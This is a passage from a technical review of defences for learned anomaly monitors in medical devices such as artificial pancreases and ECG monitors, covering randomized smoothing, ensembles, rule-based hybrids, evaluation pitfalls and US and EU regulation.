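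Recall is an incomplete measure of fairness because it doesn't count false alarms. As in the group's 2024 experiment, the attack on the glucose data raised readings into the high range. A detector trained on people with mostly normal glucose could catch more of these false readings by flagging high values, but it would then also flag people whose glucose really is high. The researchers explain the loss of precision on this dataset in a similar way, saying that some genuine readings from the excluded patients now fell outside the normal region. A full check would report the false alarm rate for each patient as well as recall.

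The method also depends on how it measures vulnerability. The groups stayed the same when the researchers changed the weight in the risk score by up to 20%, but larger changes sometimes altered them. The researchers recommend having a clinician help set the score. They also note that their datasets are too short to show what happens when a patient recovers or changes treatment over several months.

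### A guarantee from random noise

Neither adversarial training nor ROAST can prove that an attack within the budget will fail. Randomized smoothing can. The device adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that, with two possible answers, this result stays the same for any change smaller than:

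R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gives the most common answer. Φ⁻¹(p) converts p into a number of standard deviations. For example, a p of 97.7% gives 2. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the readings.

The device can only estimate p, so the guarantee depends on how many copies it runs. The table shows the best case, in which all copies agree, for six CGM readings with added noise of 10 mg/dL. Each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

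| Noisy copies | R (mg/dL) | Allowed change if spread evenly over six readings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 6 mg/dL each |
| 1,000 | 25 | 10 mg/dL each |
| 100,000 | 38 | 16 mg/dL each |

An attacker who raises all six readings by 50 mg/dL makes a change with a Euclidean distance of 122 mg/dL, far outside every guarantee in the table. For an ECG with 3,000 values, even if the detector gave the same answer on 100,000 noisy copies, the guarantee would cover a uniform change to each value of only about 7% of the added noise's standard deviation.

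The guarantee also applies to wrong answers, because it covers only whether the answer will change. Near an alarm limit, too much stability is a fault. If a detector classifies a steady 75 mg/dL as safe with an R of 25, it must also classify a steady 66 mg/dL as safe, although that is below the limit of 70.

Adding more noise extends the guarantee but makes the input harder to classify. In the 2019 experiments on a large set of photographs, raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. An attacker may also be able to split the votes so evenly that the software declines to answer. An artificial pancreas would then have to use its fallback dose.

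Running so many copies takes time. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each small image and 110 seconds for each large one on a desktop graphics processor. A plain answer from 100 copies of a large image took 0.15 seconds. An artificial pancreas has five minutes between readings, and a model that uses six numbers is tiny, so battery life might limit the device more than delay. A worn heart monitor that checks every beat has less than a second for each one, and its processor is much slower than a desktop graphics processor.

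### Faster defences for ECGs

Recent work on ECGs aims to provide similar protection with a single run of the model. *CPR* describes a network that separates the main waves of each heartbeat from the background and classifies the rhythm from the waves alone. Training also penalises differences between the network's internal representations of an ECG and of an attacked copy. The comparison below used the smooth attack of Han and colleagues.

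| Defence | F1 without attack | F1 under smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| A learned denoiser | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training | 0.795 | 0.712 |

CPR matched randomized smoothing in this test without needing repeated runs, but it has no guaranteed radius. Its theoretical argument covers only changes outside the main waves, and a smooth attack can alter the waves too. Adversarial training did best, partly because the network had trained on the same kind of attack that the test used. The denoiser did worse than no defence. On a second dataset, which it had not trained on, CPR had an F1 score of 0.437 under attack, compared with 0.392 for an undefended network.

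Another option is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several models. It helps little if one altered input misleads them all, as often happens with models trained for the same task. Wiedeman and Wang made the networks differ by penalising each one for learning features that could be predicted from another network's features, and by giving them different frequency bands of the ECG. The penalty added about 10 minutes to roughly 355 minutes of training per network, and the frequency split added no noticeable time.

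The attacker had full knowledge of all the networks in an ensemble and attacked them at once. The table gives results for single-lead ECGs under the smooth attack at two budgets, the larger five times the smaller. The last column is an average over all possible uncertainty thresholds.

| Ensemble | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy, smaller attack | Accuracy, larger attack | Wrong answers marked uncertain, larger attack |
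|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 68.9% | 3.3% | 17% |
| Made to differ | 85.6% | 67.1% | 3.9% | 67% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 79.5% | 59.2% | 23% |

Making the networks differ did not stop the attacks, but it made the ensemble much better at marking its wrong answers as uncertain. This is useful in a hospital, where a clinician can review uncertain cases. It helps less in a device that acts on its own, because after a strong attack almost every answer is either wrong or uncertain. The attacks were designed to produce wrong answers, but an attacker could also try to make the networks agree on the same wrong answer.

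### Why a second detector does not settle the matter

It seems easier to notice that someone has altered an input than to classify it correctly anyway. Tramèr proved that the two tasks are almost equally hard if computing time is unlimited. Suppose a detector accepts genuine inputs and classifies them correctly. For any change of size up to ε, it either rejects the altered input or still classifies it correctly. A developer could turn it into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

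1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use its answer.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within a distance of ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the answer for that one.

The search always succeeds because the genuine input is within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered one, so it is within ε of the genuine one. Within that distance, the detector gives the correct answer for any input it accepts.

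The search is usually far too slow for practical use, but it needs no additional training data. If resisting attacks takes many training examples, as in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, then detecting attacks does too. Adding a detector can at best double the size of the changes that a system withstands. An independent measurement that the attacker cannot alter is more valuable, because it makes attacks easier both to resist and to detect.

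Tramèr used the proof to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. For example, one detector for small photographs reportedly had 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known one reached 30%. Either the developers had unknowingly made a breakthrough, or their tests were too weak. Later attacks broke many of these detectors.

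The main weakness was that most developers had tested against fixed attacks, designed without regard to the detector. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Against a forecasting model with an anomaly detector in front of it, the attacker looks for the change that causes the largest forecast error while keeping the anomaly score below the threshold. Carlini and Wagner showed how much adaptive attacks matter in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) by bypassing ten detection methods, many of which failed even against an attacker who did not know about them.

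A detector that fails against an adaptive attack may still be useful, since real attackers may know less than the test assumes. But a manufacturer cannot rely on keeping the detector secret, because attacks developed on a substitute model often work on the real one. In a credible test, the attacker therefore knows the detector's design, weights and threshold, and the testers report recall at a fixed false alarm rate. They also try several kinds of attack, because a single attack may miss a harmful change to the input that another would find.

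## Combining learned detectors with physical models and safety rules

Adversarial training and ROAST change the examples that a detector learns from. Engineers also know some facts that a detector should not have to learn from examples. For instance, insulin lowers glucose, and a pump cannot take back a dose. A hybrid monitor combines a learned model with a physical model or explicit safety rules that encode this knowledge.

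Developers combine learned detectors with physical models and safety rules in three main ways. They can add rules to the training loss, so that the network is penalised for contradicting them. They can use a physical model to predict what it can, and train the network only on what that model leaves unexplained. Or they can leave the learned detector unchanged and add a simple rule layer that can override its output.

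### Rules in the training loss

In *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) wrote 12 rules for an artificial pancreas. Each rule describes a command that is unsafe in a particular situation. Under one rule, any command other than stopping insulin is unsafe when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. Most of the others depend on how glucose compares with its target and whether glucose and active insulin are rising or falling.

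The training software then minimises:

loss = ordinary loss + w × |y − I|

Here y is the network's estimate of the probability that a command is unsafe. I is 1 if the situation matches any rule and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight given to the rules. Suppose glucose is 65 mg/dL and the controller keeps insulin running, which matches a rule, so I is 1. A y of 0.9 adds 0.1w to the loss, and a y of 0.2 adds 0.8w.

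The rules matter most when the data are ambiguous. Suppose 30% of the training examples that match a rule led to a hazard, and the network cannot tell them from the other 70%. Ordinary training pushes its output towards 0.30, which counts as "safe". With w set to 1, the output that minimises the loss is about 0.55, which counts as "unsafe", whether or not the rule is correct. The network then catches the hazards in this group but also raises false alarms for the other 70%.

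The rules apply only during training, so the finished network runs as fast as before but can still give an answer that breaks them.

### Five monitors under noise and attack

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on two simulated artificial pancreases with 20 patient profiles in all. One used the OpenAPS controller, and the other used a simpler basal-bolus controller. They ran 8,800 simulations on each, which gave 1.32 million samples per system. They trained two types of network, an LSTM and a plain network with two main layers and no memory, each with and without the rules. They also built a monitor that used only the rules. The table gives F1 scores on unaltered data.

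| Monitor | OpenAPS system | Basal-bolus system |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Plain network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Plain network trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The rules improved the plain network's score, especially where it had been low, but lowered the LSTM's score on both systems. A likely reason is that the rules alone are less accurate than either network, so they correct errors in a weak network but introduce errors into a strong one. Zhou and colleagues call the LSTM's accuracy "comparable", and it fell by only one percentage point on each system, but accuracy understates the decline because most samples are safe.

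The researchers then added Gaussian noise to the sensor data, with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1 times that of the data. For a patient whose glucose has a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL, this would be 4 to 40 mg/dL, compared with an average CGM error of about 10 mg/dL. On the OpenAPS system, F1 fell by 36.8% for the LSTM and 9.1% for the plain network, both trained without rules. If these are relative falls, the LSTM dropped from 0.93 to about 0.59, which put it below the plain network, which dropped from 0.89 to about 0.81. Zhou and colleagues suggest that noise disturbs both the LSTM's current input and its memory of earlier readings.

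On the basal-bolus system, the LSTM's performance dropped less. The plain network's F1 score rose as noise increased, probably because extra alarms raised its low recall.

The white-box attack used the fast gradient sign method to alter both the sensor readings and the commands sent to the monitor. In one example, a tiny change to the input moved the output from "unsafe" with 93.39% confidence to "safe" with 99.98% confidence. A device that triggered human review only when its monitor's confidence was low would have let this command through.

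### What robustness error leaves out

Robustness error is the share of samples for which noise or an attack changes the monitor's output. Training with rules reduced it by up to 54.2% on average under white-box attack and up to 22.2% under noise. In a black-box attack designed on a substitute network, the error of the LSTM without rules stayed below 23%, about half its white-box level. Training with rules cut the black-box error by more than 90%.

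Robustness error is the share of a monitor's outputs that an attack changes, regardless of how much harm the changes cause. Suppose an attack changes 20 of monitor A's 1,000 outputs from a correct warning to "safe", and 60 of monitor B's 1,000 outputs from "safe" to a false alarm. Monitor A has the lower robustness error, 2% compared with 6%, but only monitor A misses hazards because of the attack. A monitor that always output "safe" would have a robustness error of zero and would miss every hazard.

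The F1 scores under attack are better evidence, and they also support using the rules. The LSTM trained with rules scored highest on both systems, despite its lower score on clean data. However, Zhou and colleagues used only a one-step attack, and PGD would have been a harder test. The monitors only classified samples, so the experiment does not measure what would have happened to the patients.

### Learning only what the physical model misses

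The operating table studied by Puder and colleagues uses physical knowledge in a different way. A Kalman filter, which predicts the next measurement and corrects itself when the measurement arrives, tracks the patient's centre of gravity as the table's back section moves. The filter treats the patient as two rigid parts, with 63% of the mass in the upper body and 37% in the lower, whereas the simulated patient has spring joints that let the body deform. The learned model therefore only has to learn the gap between the filter's estimate and the measurement, rather than the whole movement.

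The isolation forest benefited most. Positions vary widely as the table moves, so a false position is often a perfectly ordinary value. The gap stays small in every position unless something goes wrong. Using the gap instead of the raw position cut the false alarm rate from about 40% to 13% and the share of missed anomalies from about 55.5% to 18.8%. Puder and colleagues tested other combinations too:

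| Detector | Recall alone | False alarm rate alone | Recall with filter | False alarm rate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 22.5% | 1.0% | – | – |
| Isolation forest | 44.5% | 40.0% | 81.2% | 13.0% |
| LSTM | 12.0% | 0.6% | 25.5% | 0.02% |
| Autoencoder given the gap | 34.4% | 2.3% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder given estimate and measurement separately | 34.4% | 2.3% | 38.8% | 2.0% |

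The paper concludes that the hybrid version improved performance in all cases, but the autoencoder given only the gap did worse on both measures. It improved when given the filter's estimate and the measurement as separate inputs. That version also needed only 4 readings at a time instead of 30, probably because the filter's estimate already summarises the earlier ones.

None of the combinations is ready for an operating room. The system checks the position ten times a second, so a 13% false alarm rate means more than one false alarm a second. The LSTM with the filter raised one false alarm in about 6,200 normal samples, or roughly six an hour, but it missed three quarters of the anomalous samples. Every detector caught the sudden jumps, but only the autoencoders caught a reading stuck at one value, and only in one of the two directions measured.

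Puder and colleagues suggest using several detectors, because each finds different anomalies. They also suggest raising an alarm only when at least two detectors agree. These suggestions conflict, because an anomaly that only one detector can find would never raise an alarm.

The results come from five hours of simulated movement of one part of the operating table. The argument for a physical model is still strong for this kind of equipment because data are scarce. Puder and colleagues point out that a maker of operating tables can use data from a few hundred to a thousand tables a year, while a car maker can collect data from millions of vehicles.

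### A model of one patient

Human physiology has no equation as simple as the one for a tilting table, so some researchers learn the predictive model from data too. *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT* (Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on one person's normal recordings of eight vital signs, including heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen. The network predicts the next value of each sign, and a Kalman filter compares the prediction with the reading. From each window of 30 consecutive differences, the software calculates 18 features, such as their average size, their trend and whether two signs that normally move together have stopped doing so. A small neural network then classifies the window as normal or attacked.

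| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with the patient model | 97.3% | 3.6% | 0.943 |
| Same type of classifier without the patient model | 46.4% | 9.3% | 0.546 |
| Isolation forest applied to the gaps | 81.2% | 35.1% | 0.603 |
| Simple threshold on the gaps | 98.1% | 99.5% | 0.438 |

The simple threshold flagged almost everything, so a physical or patient-specific model alone does not make a good detector. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of the same five kinds of attack used in the test.

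There is reason to doubt that the main result would hold in use. The patient model's predictions were only 7.4% more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. If such a model received the false readings, its predictions would soon shift to match a constant false offset, and the gap between predictions and readings would shrink. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model receives only clean history or predicts from the readings as received. A device under attack has no clean history, so if the tests supplied it, they made detection much easier.

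The test also covered one person and 15 synthetic attacks. Attacked windows made up about 28% of the test data, so precision would be far lower where attacks are rare.

### KnowSafe: correcting the dose as well

A monitor for an artificial pancreas also has to decide what dose to give once it has rejected one. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, which they revised in 2025, use rules at each step of that decision:

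1. One network forecasts glucose and active insulin 30 minutes ahead, and another forecasts two hours ahead. Training penalises forecasts that change faster than the body could.
2. If a forecast leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, a search algorithm looks for a path back to the target range. On this path, glucose may not fall by more than 5 mg/dL or rise by more than 3 mg/dL in five minutes.
3. A third network turns the path into doses. Training penalises doses that break rules about the right correction in each situation.

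The team reran 6,545 simulations in which a faulty or attacked controller had caused a hazard, and counted how often each method kept glucose in the safe range.

| Method | Hazards prevented |
|---|---|
| KnowSafe | 92.8% |
| KnowSafe's forecasts, with one network choosing the dose directly | 88.5% |
| One network that replaces the controller's dose when they disagree | 85.4% |
| KnowSafe's design without the rules | 52.7% |
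| Rules only | 50.9% |
| Physical model only | 21.1% |

The rules alone detect a dangerous situation but do not calculate an exact dose, while the networks without rules calculate a dose that may not suit the situation. The physical model's poor result is weaker evidence about physical models in general, because this one predicted only five minutes ahead, which is far too short when insulin takes more than an hour to peak.

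The success rate is not enough because it leaves out needless interventions and the new hazards a method causes. The single network that replaced the controller's dose prevented 85.4% of hazards, but it intervened needlessly in 96.9% of 11,095 harmless simulations and caused a new hazard in 21.3%. KnowSafe intervened needlessly in 5.4% and caused no new hazards.

These simulations were easier than daily life because each covered about 12 hours overnight after dinner, with no further meals or exercise. Zhou and colleagues trained separate models for each virtual patient and say that a change in a patient's physiology would require retraining. With data from real people, they could test only the forecasts, because the recordings contain few hazards. In one dataset, the forecasts had an average error of 6.35 mg/dL, slightly lower than the 7.19 mg/dL of an earlier physical model.

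### A rule layer with the final say

An override layer checks each command before it reaches the pump and blocks or reduces any command that breaks a fixed rule. Unlike a rule in the training loss, the override applies every time. Engineers can also test a few fixed rules far more thoroughly than they can test a neural network. The method works with any controller, however complicated.

Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, put such a layer around a large language model that proposes an insulin dose and explains it in words. The layer reduces any dose that would take active insulin above a limit set for the patient. When glucose is low and falling fast, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL per minute, it blocks all insulin except the background supply.

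The override did not prevent all extreme events in simulation. Sarkar counted a failure when glucose went below 40 or above 600 mg/dL:

| Controller | Failures, adults | Failures, adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with override (LLaMA 3.1 8B) | 1.60% | 1.48% |
| Learned controller that it imitated | 2.79% | 4.93% |
| Conventional dosing with announced meals | 0.35% | 0% |

The language model did better than the controller it had learned from, but conventional dosing was safer than both, even with realistic errors in counting carbohydrates. The comparison somewhat favors conventional dosing, because the language model received no warning of meals. The failures also show the limits of the override, which can reduce or block a dose but cannot remove insulin that is already active or add insulin that the model failed to give.

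An override can also use a forecast instead of a fixed limit, as Kwon and colleagues' shield does. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) reports that a safety filter based on probabilities made a learned controller steadier and safer. Such a filter can act earlier than a fixed limit, but it adds a second learned model, which may be wrong.

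### A proof that glucose stays in range

Some engineers want a proof that the whole system is safe. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with no learned model that provably keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL under stated conditions. The controller has the pump deliver more insulin, up to the pump's maximum, as glucose rises towards the upper limit, and none as glucose falls towards the lower limit.

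The proof works by contradiction. Suppose glucose reaches 180 mg/dL for the first time. By then the controller has built up strong insulin action, and one condition of the proof is that this action outweighs the effect of the largest possible meal. Glucose must therefore be falling, so it could not have reached the limit from below.

At 70 mg/dL the controller can only stop the pump and wait. The body's own tendency to restore glucose must then raise it faster than the insulin that is still active lowers it. With the paper's typical values, that tendency raises glucose by only 0.28 mg/dL per minute, so the proof holds only if very little insulin is still active.

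The proof assumes that the patient's physiology lies within known ranges and that meals and estimation errors have known maximums. Singh and colleagues set the maximum estimation error at three standard deviations of a Kalman filter's error. If errors follow a bell curve, about 0.3% of estimates would exceed that limit, or about five a week with a reading every five minutes.

On the simple three-variable model used in the proof, glucose stayed in range 100% of the time, including in 300 simulations with varied patients and meals. On a more detailed simulator with 13 variables and three meals a day, six virtual patients averaged 93.4% of the time in range. They spent about an hour and a half a day above 180 mg/dL but never fell below 70. This is good control by clinical standards, but it falls short of the theorem's guarantee, which covers only the equations in the proof. A real patient differs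 from those equations at least as much as the detailed simulator does.

### Wrong rules and atypical patients

Hybrids depend on the quality of the knowledge built into them. The rules used by Zhou and colleagues scored an F1 of 0.56 on the basal-bolus system. They report that 39.3% of its samples were faulty. If those are the samples a monitor should flag, flagging every sample would score about the same.

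Some of the rules are too simple. One treats stopping insulin as unsafe whenever glucose is above its target. If the target is 120 mg/dL and glucose is 125 and falling quickly, with several units of insulin still active, stopping insulin is sensible, but the rule classifies it as a hazard. The corresponding rule in KnowSafe avoids this mistake because it applies only when active insulin is below a limit. None of the rules in either paper includes exercise or illness.

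A rule can also contain a numerical error. *An Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Network Architecture for Predictive Insulin Delivery* (2026) describes an emergency check that runs on every CGM reading before the neural network does. It fits a line through the last ten readings, allows for the sensor's delay and blocks insulin if glucose is falling at about 25 mg/dL per minute or faster. Sarkar's example uses 2 mg/dL per minute. Ten readings at five-minute intervals span 45 minutes, so at the stated rate glucose would fall by 1,125 mg/dL. No patient's glucose could fall that far, so if the number is not a misprint, the check would never be triggered by a real emergency. A reviewer can find such an error by reading the rule, which would not work for a mistake in a network's weights.

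Physical models rely on assumptions about the typical patient. The operating table's filter uses the body proportions of a standard patient, and Puder and colleagues expect it to flag people outside those norms as anomalies. To compensate, their system chooses a learned model based on the patient's weight. This helps only if the training data include enough patients of similar weight and build.

Glucose control can worsen sharply when a controller's settings don't match the patient. Singh and colleagues tested several controllers on a virtual patient three times as sensitive to insulin as the controllers were set up for. With the sliding mode controller, an established design, time in range fell from 96% to 64%, and glucose was below 70 mg/dL 35% of the time. Two predictive controllers were hardly affected, so the effect depends on the controller's design as well as the patient.

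### One false sensor can mislead every part

In most of these designs, the rule, the physical model and the neural network are not independent safeguards because they all read the same CGM. If it shows 110 mg/dL when true glucose is 60, as in the earlier example, neither the rule about glucose below 70 nor Sarkar's lockout below 100 applies. KnowSafe's forecast starts from 110 and may predict a safe night.

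Combining safeguards helps much less when the same false readings cause them to fail together. Suppose a rule layer and a learned monitor each miss 1% of unsafe commands. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1 unsafe command in 10,000. If half of each one's misses come from the same false readings, both miss at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many.

A Kalman filter can also follow a false reading if the error grows slowly, because each reading pulls its estimate towards the sensor. If the filter expects steady glucose and the sensor drifts by r with each reading, the gap levels off at:

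gap = r / K

With a gain K of 0.25, as in the first section, and a drift of 2 mg/dL per reading, the gap never exceeds 8 mg/dL. After about two hours the sensor is off by 50 mg/dL, but a detector with a threshold of 15 mg/dL has not flagged it.

In their main tests, Zhou and colleagues assume that KnowSafe receives sound sensor data. In an additional test, they let an attacker alter the sensor data and added a separate detector that compares each reading with a learned forecast and sums the errors over time. After an alarm, KnowSafe ignored the sensor and estimated glucose from earlier, trusted readings. It still prevented 88.7% of hazards, compared with 92.8% when the sensor was sound, but the share of simulations in which glucose fell below 70 mg/dL rose from 0.7% to 3.5%.

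They also tried attacks designed to avoid detection. The detector caught large false readings within a few control cycles, and small ones did not change the insulin doses enough to cause a hazard. This suggests that a good forecast limits the damage an attacker can do. However, glucose is easiest to forecast on a night without meals. A detector that must tolerate unannounced snacks needs a looser threshold, which leaves more room for false readings.

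The pump's record of delivered insulin provides a partly independent check on the glucose sensor. Suppose a pump has delivered two units more than usual, and each unit normally lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL. If the reading has not changed after several hours, it is 80 mg/dL higher than expected. A false reading, an unannounced snack or a blocked tube could each explain the difference, so the monitor could withhold further insulin until the wearer does a finger-prick test.

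## What regulators ask of a learned monitor

Regulators authorise a whole device, so a maker who adds a learned monitor has to show how much safer the monitor makes it. US and EU rules cover unrepresentative data, noisy inputs, attacks and changes after release, but they rarely specify a test or a passing result, so the maker has to propose and defend both.

### Where the monitor enters the safety file

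Three international standards influence what goes into the file. They are voluntary, but regulators in the US and the EU widely accept compliance with them as evidence that a maker has worked properly.

ISO 14971, the standard for risk management, requires the maker to list the ways the device could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and add measures to reduce the risks that are too high. A learned monitor is one such measure, and the risk management file ties it to a specific risk, such as the controller setting too high an insulin dose and causing dangerously low glucose. A monitor that blocks a dose or sounds an alarm counts as a protective measure. The standard ranks protective measures below a design that removes the hazard and above a warning in the manual.

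The maker must also verify that the measure is in place and that it works, as NSF's *Challenges at the Intersection of Medical Device Software and Machine Learning* explains. It is easy to confirm that a monitor is installed and running, but checking that it works requires the testing described in earlier sections. NSF, which sells consulting on the subject, argues that poor records of how a model was developed can make this check impossible.

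IEC 62304 covers software development and sorts software by the worst harm a failure could cause: none (class A), non-serious injury (class B), or serious injury or death (class C). A monitor that guards against severe low glucose would normally belong in class C, which requires the most documentation. But NSF points out that the standard does not cover the software that prepares the data and trains the model. If a training script reads one hospital's glucose values as mg/dL when they are in mmol/L, the model will learn from readings 18 times too low, even if the code in the device has no errors.

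IEC 60601-1-8 applies if the monitor sounds alarms. The maker gives each alarm a priority based on how badly and how soon the patient could be harmed, and the standard specifies how each priority looks and sounds. The standard also separates alarms about the patient from alarms about the equipment. A detector that outputs only "abnormal" cannot tell the two apart, so someone wearing a glucose monitor would not know whether to eat sugar or replace the sensor. The standard sets no maximum false alarm rate.

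### How much credit a monitor earns

The monitor reduces a risk only as far as its miss rate allows:

dangerous commands that get through = dangerous commands issued × miss rate

Suppose 100,000 people use an artificial pancreas whose controller issues one dangerous command every ten years of use, or 10,000 a year across all users. A monitor that misses 1% of these commands lets 100 through each year, a hundredfold reduction. If a monitor catches all 300 independent anomalies in a test, the strongest claim its maker can make by the rule of three is that it misses at most about 1% of such anomalies, with 95% confidence.

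The calculation fails if the monitor tends to miss the same cases that the controller gets wrong. Suppose false sensor readings cause 1,000 of 10,000 dangerous commands. The monitor uses the same sensor, so it misses all of those, along with 1% of the other 9,000. Then 1,090 commands get through, about a ninefold reduction. Cutting the miss rate on the other 9,000 to 0.1% would still let 1,009 through, so a second glucose measurement could help this device more than a better model would.

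Like a shared sensor, a shared processor or simulator can make the monitor and the controller fail together. A single crash can stop both if they run on one processor. If engineers tuned the controller and trained the monitor on the same simulator, neither may handle a situation that the simulator leaves out.

The maker also has to count the harm from the monitor's own mistakes, because ISO 14971 requires a check for new risks. A safety file for the decision tree that Zhou and colleagues tested would need the number of new hazards as well as the number prevented.

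### United States: what is law and what is advice

A device can reach the US market by three main routes. The 510(k) route requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can set "special controls" that later devices of the same type must meet. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

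According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a device with AI can be substantially equivalent to one without it. The two must have the same intended use, and the AI must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Medtronic used the 510(k) route for its SmartGuard controller. A maker could try the same route to replace fixed safety rules with a learned monitor, but crafted inputs and unfamiliar patients arguably raise different questions.

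That document, from January 2025, contains the FDA's most detailed advice on AI in devices, but it is still a draft. Even the final version will not bind device makers, because "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its second-tier list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

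The binding duties come from statutes and regulations. Device makers must run a quality system and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The FDA's revised quality-system regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026, relies largely on the international standard ISO 13485, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds cybersecurity duties for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Congress enacted it in December 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025). Makers must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide a list of all software components. Breaking these rules is a prohibited act, according to the compliance site MedDeviceGuide.

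The law fits ordinary software flaws better than weaknesses in a model. A component list can show that a device uses a library with a known flaw, but not that a small change to the ECG makes its neural network miss atrial fibrillation. Fixing the network may also require retraining and new tests, whereas a patch can fix the library.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) advises manufacturers on how to meet these duties. The agency issued it on 3 February 2026 to replace the June 2025 version. According to MedDeviceGuide, the main change was to update references to the revised quality regulation.

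In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on generative AI in devices and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing and monitoring after release. The paper imposes no requirements. It would be relevant to a monitor that uses a large language model, but none of the detectors described in the first section uses one.

### Retraining without a new application

Retraining changes the product that the regulator reviewed. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), explains how a manufacturer can get approval for such changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, sets out how they will be developed and tested, and assesses their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

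Planned changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, and must stay within the device's intended use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. They can be automatic or manual, and can apply to all devices or only some. A change that is outside the plan or fails its acceptance criteria requires a new submission.

The maker of an artificial-pancreas monitor might plan to retrain it every six months on data from new users, keeping the same type of network and the same inputs. The plan could require recall of at least 99%, with 95% confidence, and no increase in the false alarm rate for any age group. A version that met these criteria could be released directly to users. Extending an adult device to young children would normally fall outside its intended use.

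The acceptance test can lose its value if the maker keeps repeating it. Suppose a version must catch all of 300 anomalies to pass. A candidate with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the maker tries ten such candidates whose errors are unrelated, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. A sound plan therefore limits the number of attempts, corrects for them or uses fresh test data.

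A monitor that adapts automatically to each wearer is harder to fit into a plan, because every wearer ends up with a different version and no version will have processed data from many dangerous events. The plan can include tests of the adaptation method on a large group of patients and fixed limits on how far any threshold may move. The FDA advises makers of models that update automatically or continuously to consult the agency early.

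### European Union: device law now, AI law from 2028

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, puts closed-loop systems such as an artificial pancreas in class III, the highest risk class. A notified body (an independent organisation that assesses devices) must therefore examine them before sale. The maker must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The regulation also requires software to perform reliably and repeatably, but sets no maximum miss rate.

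The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component of a device that a notified body must assess. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 and narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now covers components intended to "prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety", which includes safety monitors. It excludes AI used only for convenience or to optimise performance. However, AI whose failure would endanger health counts as a safety component in any case, so a maker could not avoid these duties by calling a monitor an "assistant".

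Article 15 of the act requires high-risk systems to reach and maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Makers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The amendments postponed these and the other high-risk duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, the date given in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

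Under the amended act, some duties, possibly including those on robustness, can be dropped where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which ones. Its guidelines on combining the two sets of rules are due by 1 August 2027, and its guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

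A maker that has sold at least one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The European Union does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. A monitor retrained twice a year could therefore lose its exemption within months, or keep it for years if regulators treat retraining as maintenance.

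MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complained in November 2025 that a related term in the act, "substantial modification", was unclear. The association also wanted a delay until August 2029, according to DLA Piper.

### Four weaknesses and the rules that cover them

The table compares the FDA's draft advice with the AI Act on the main technical limits.

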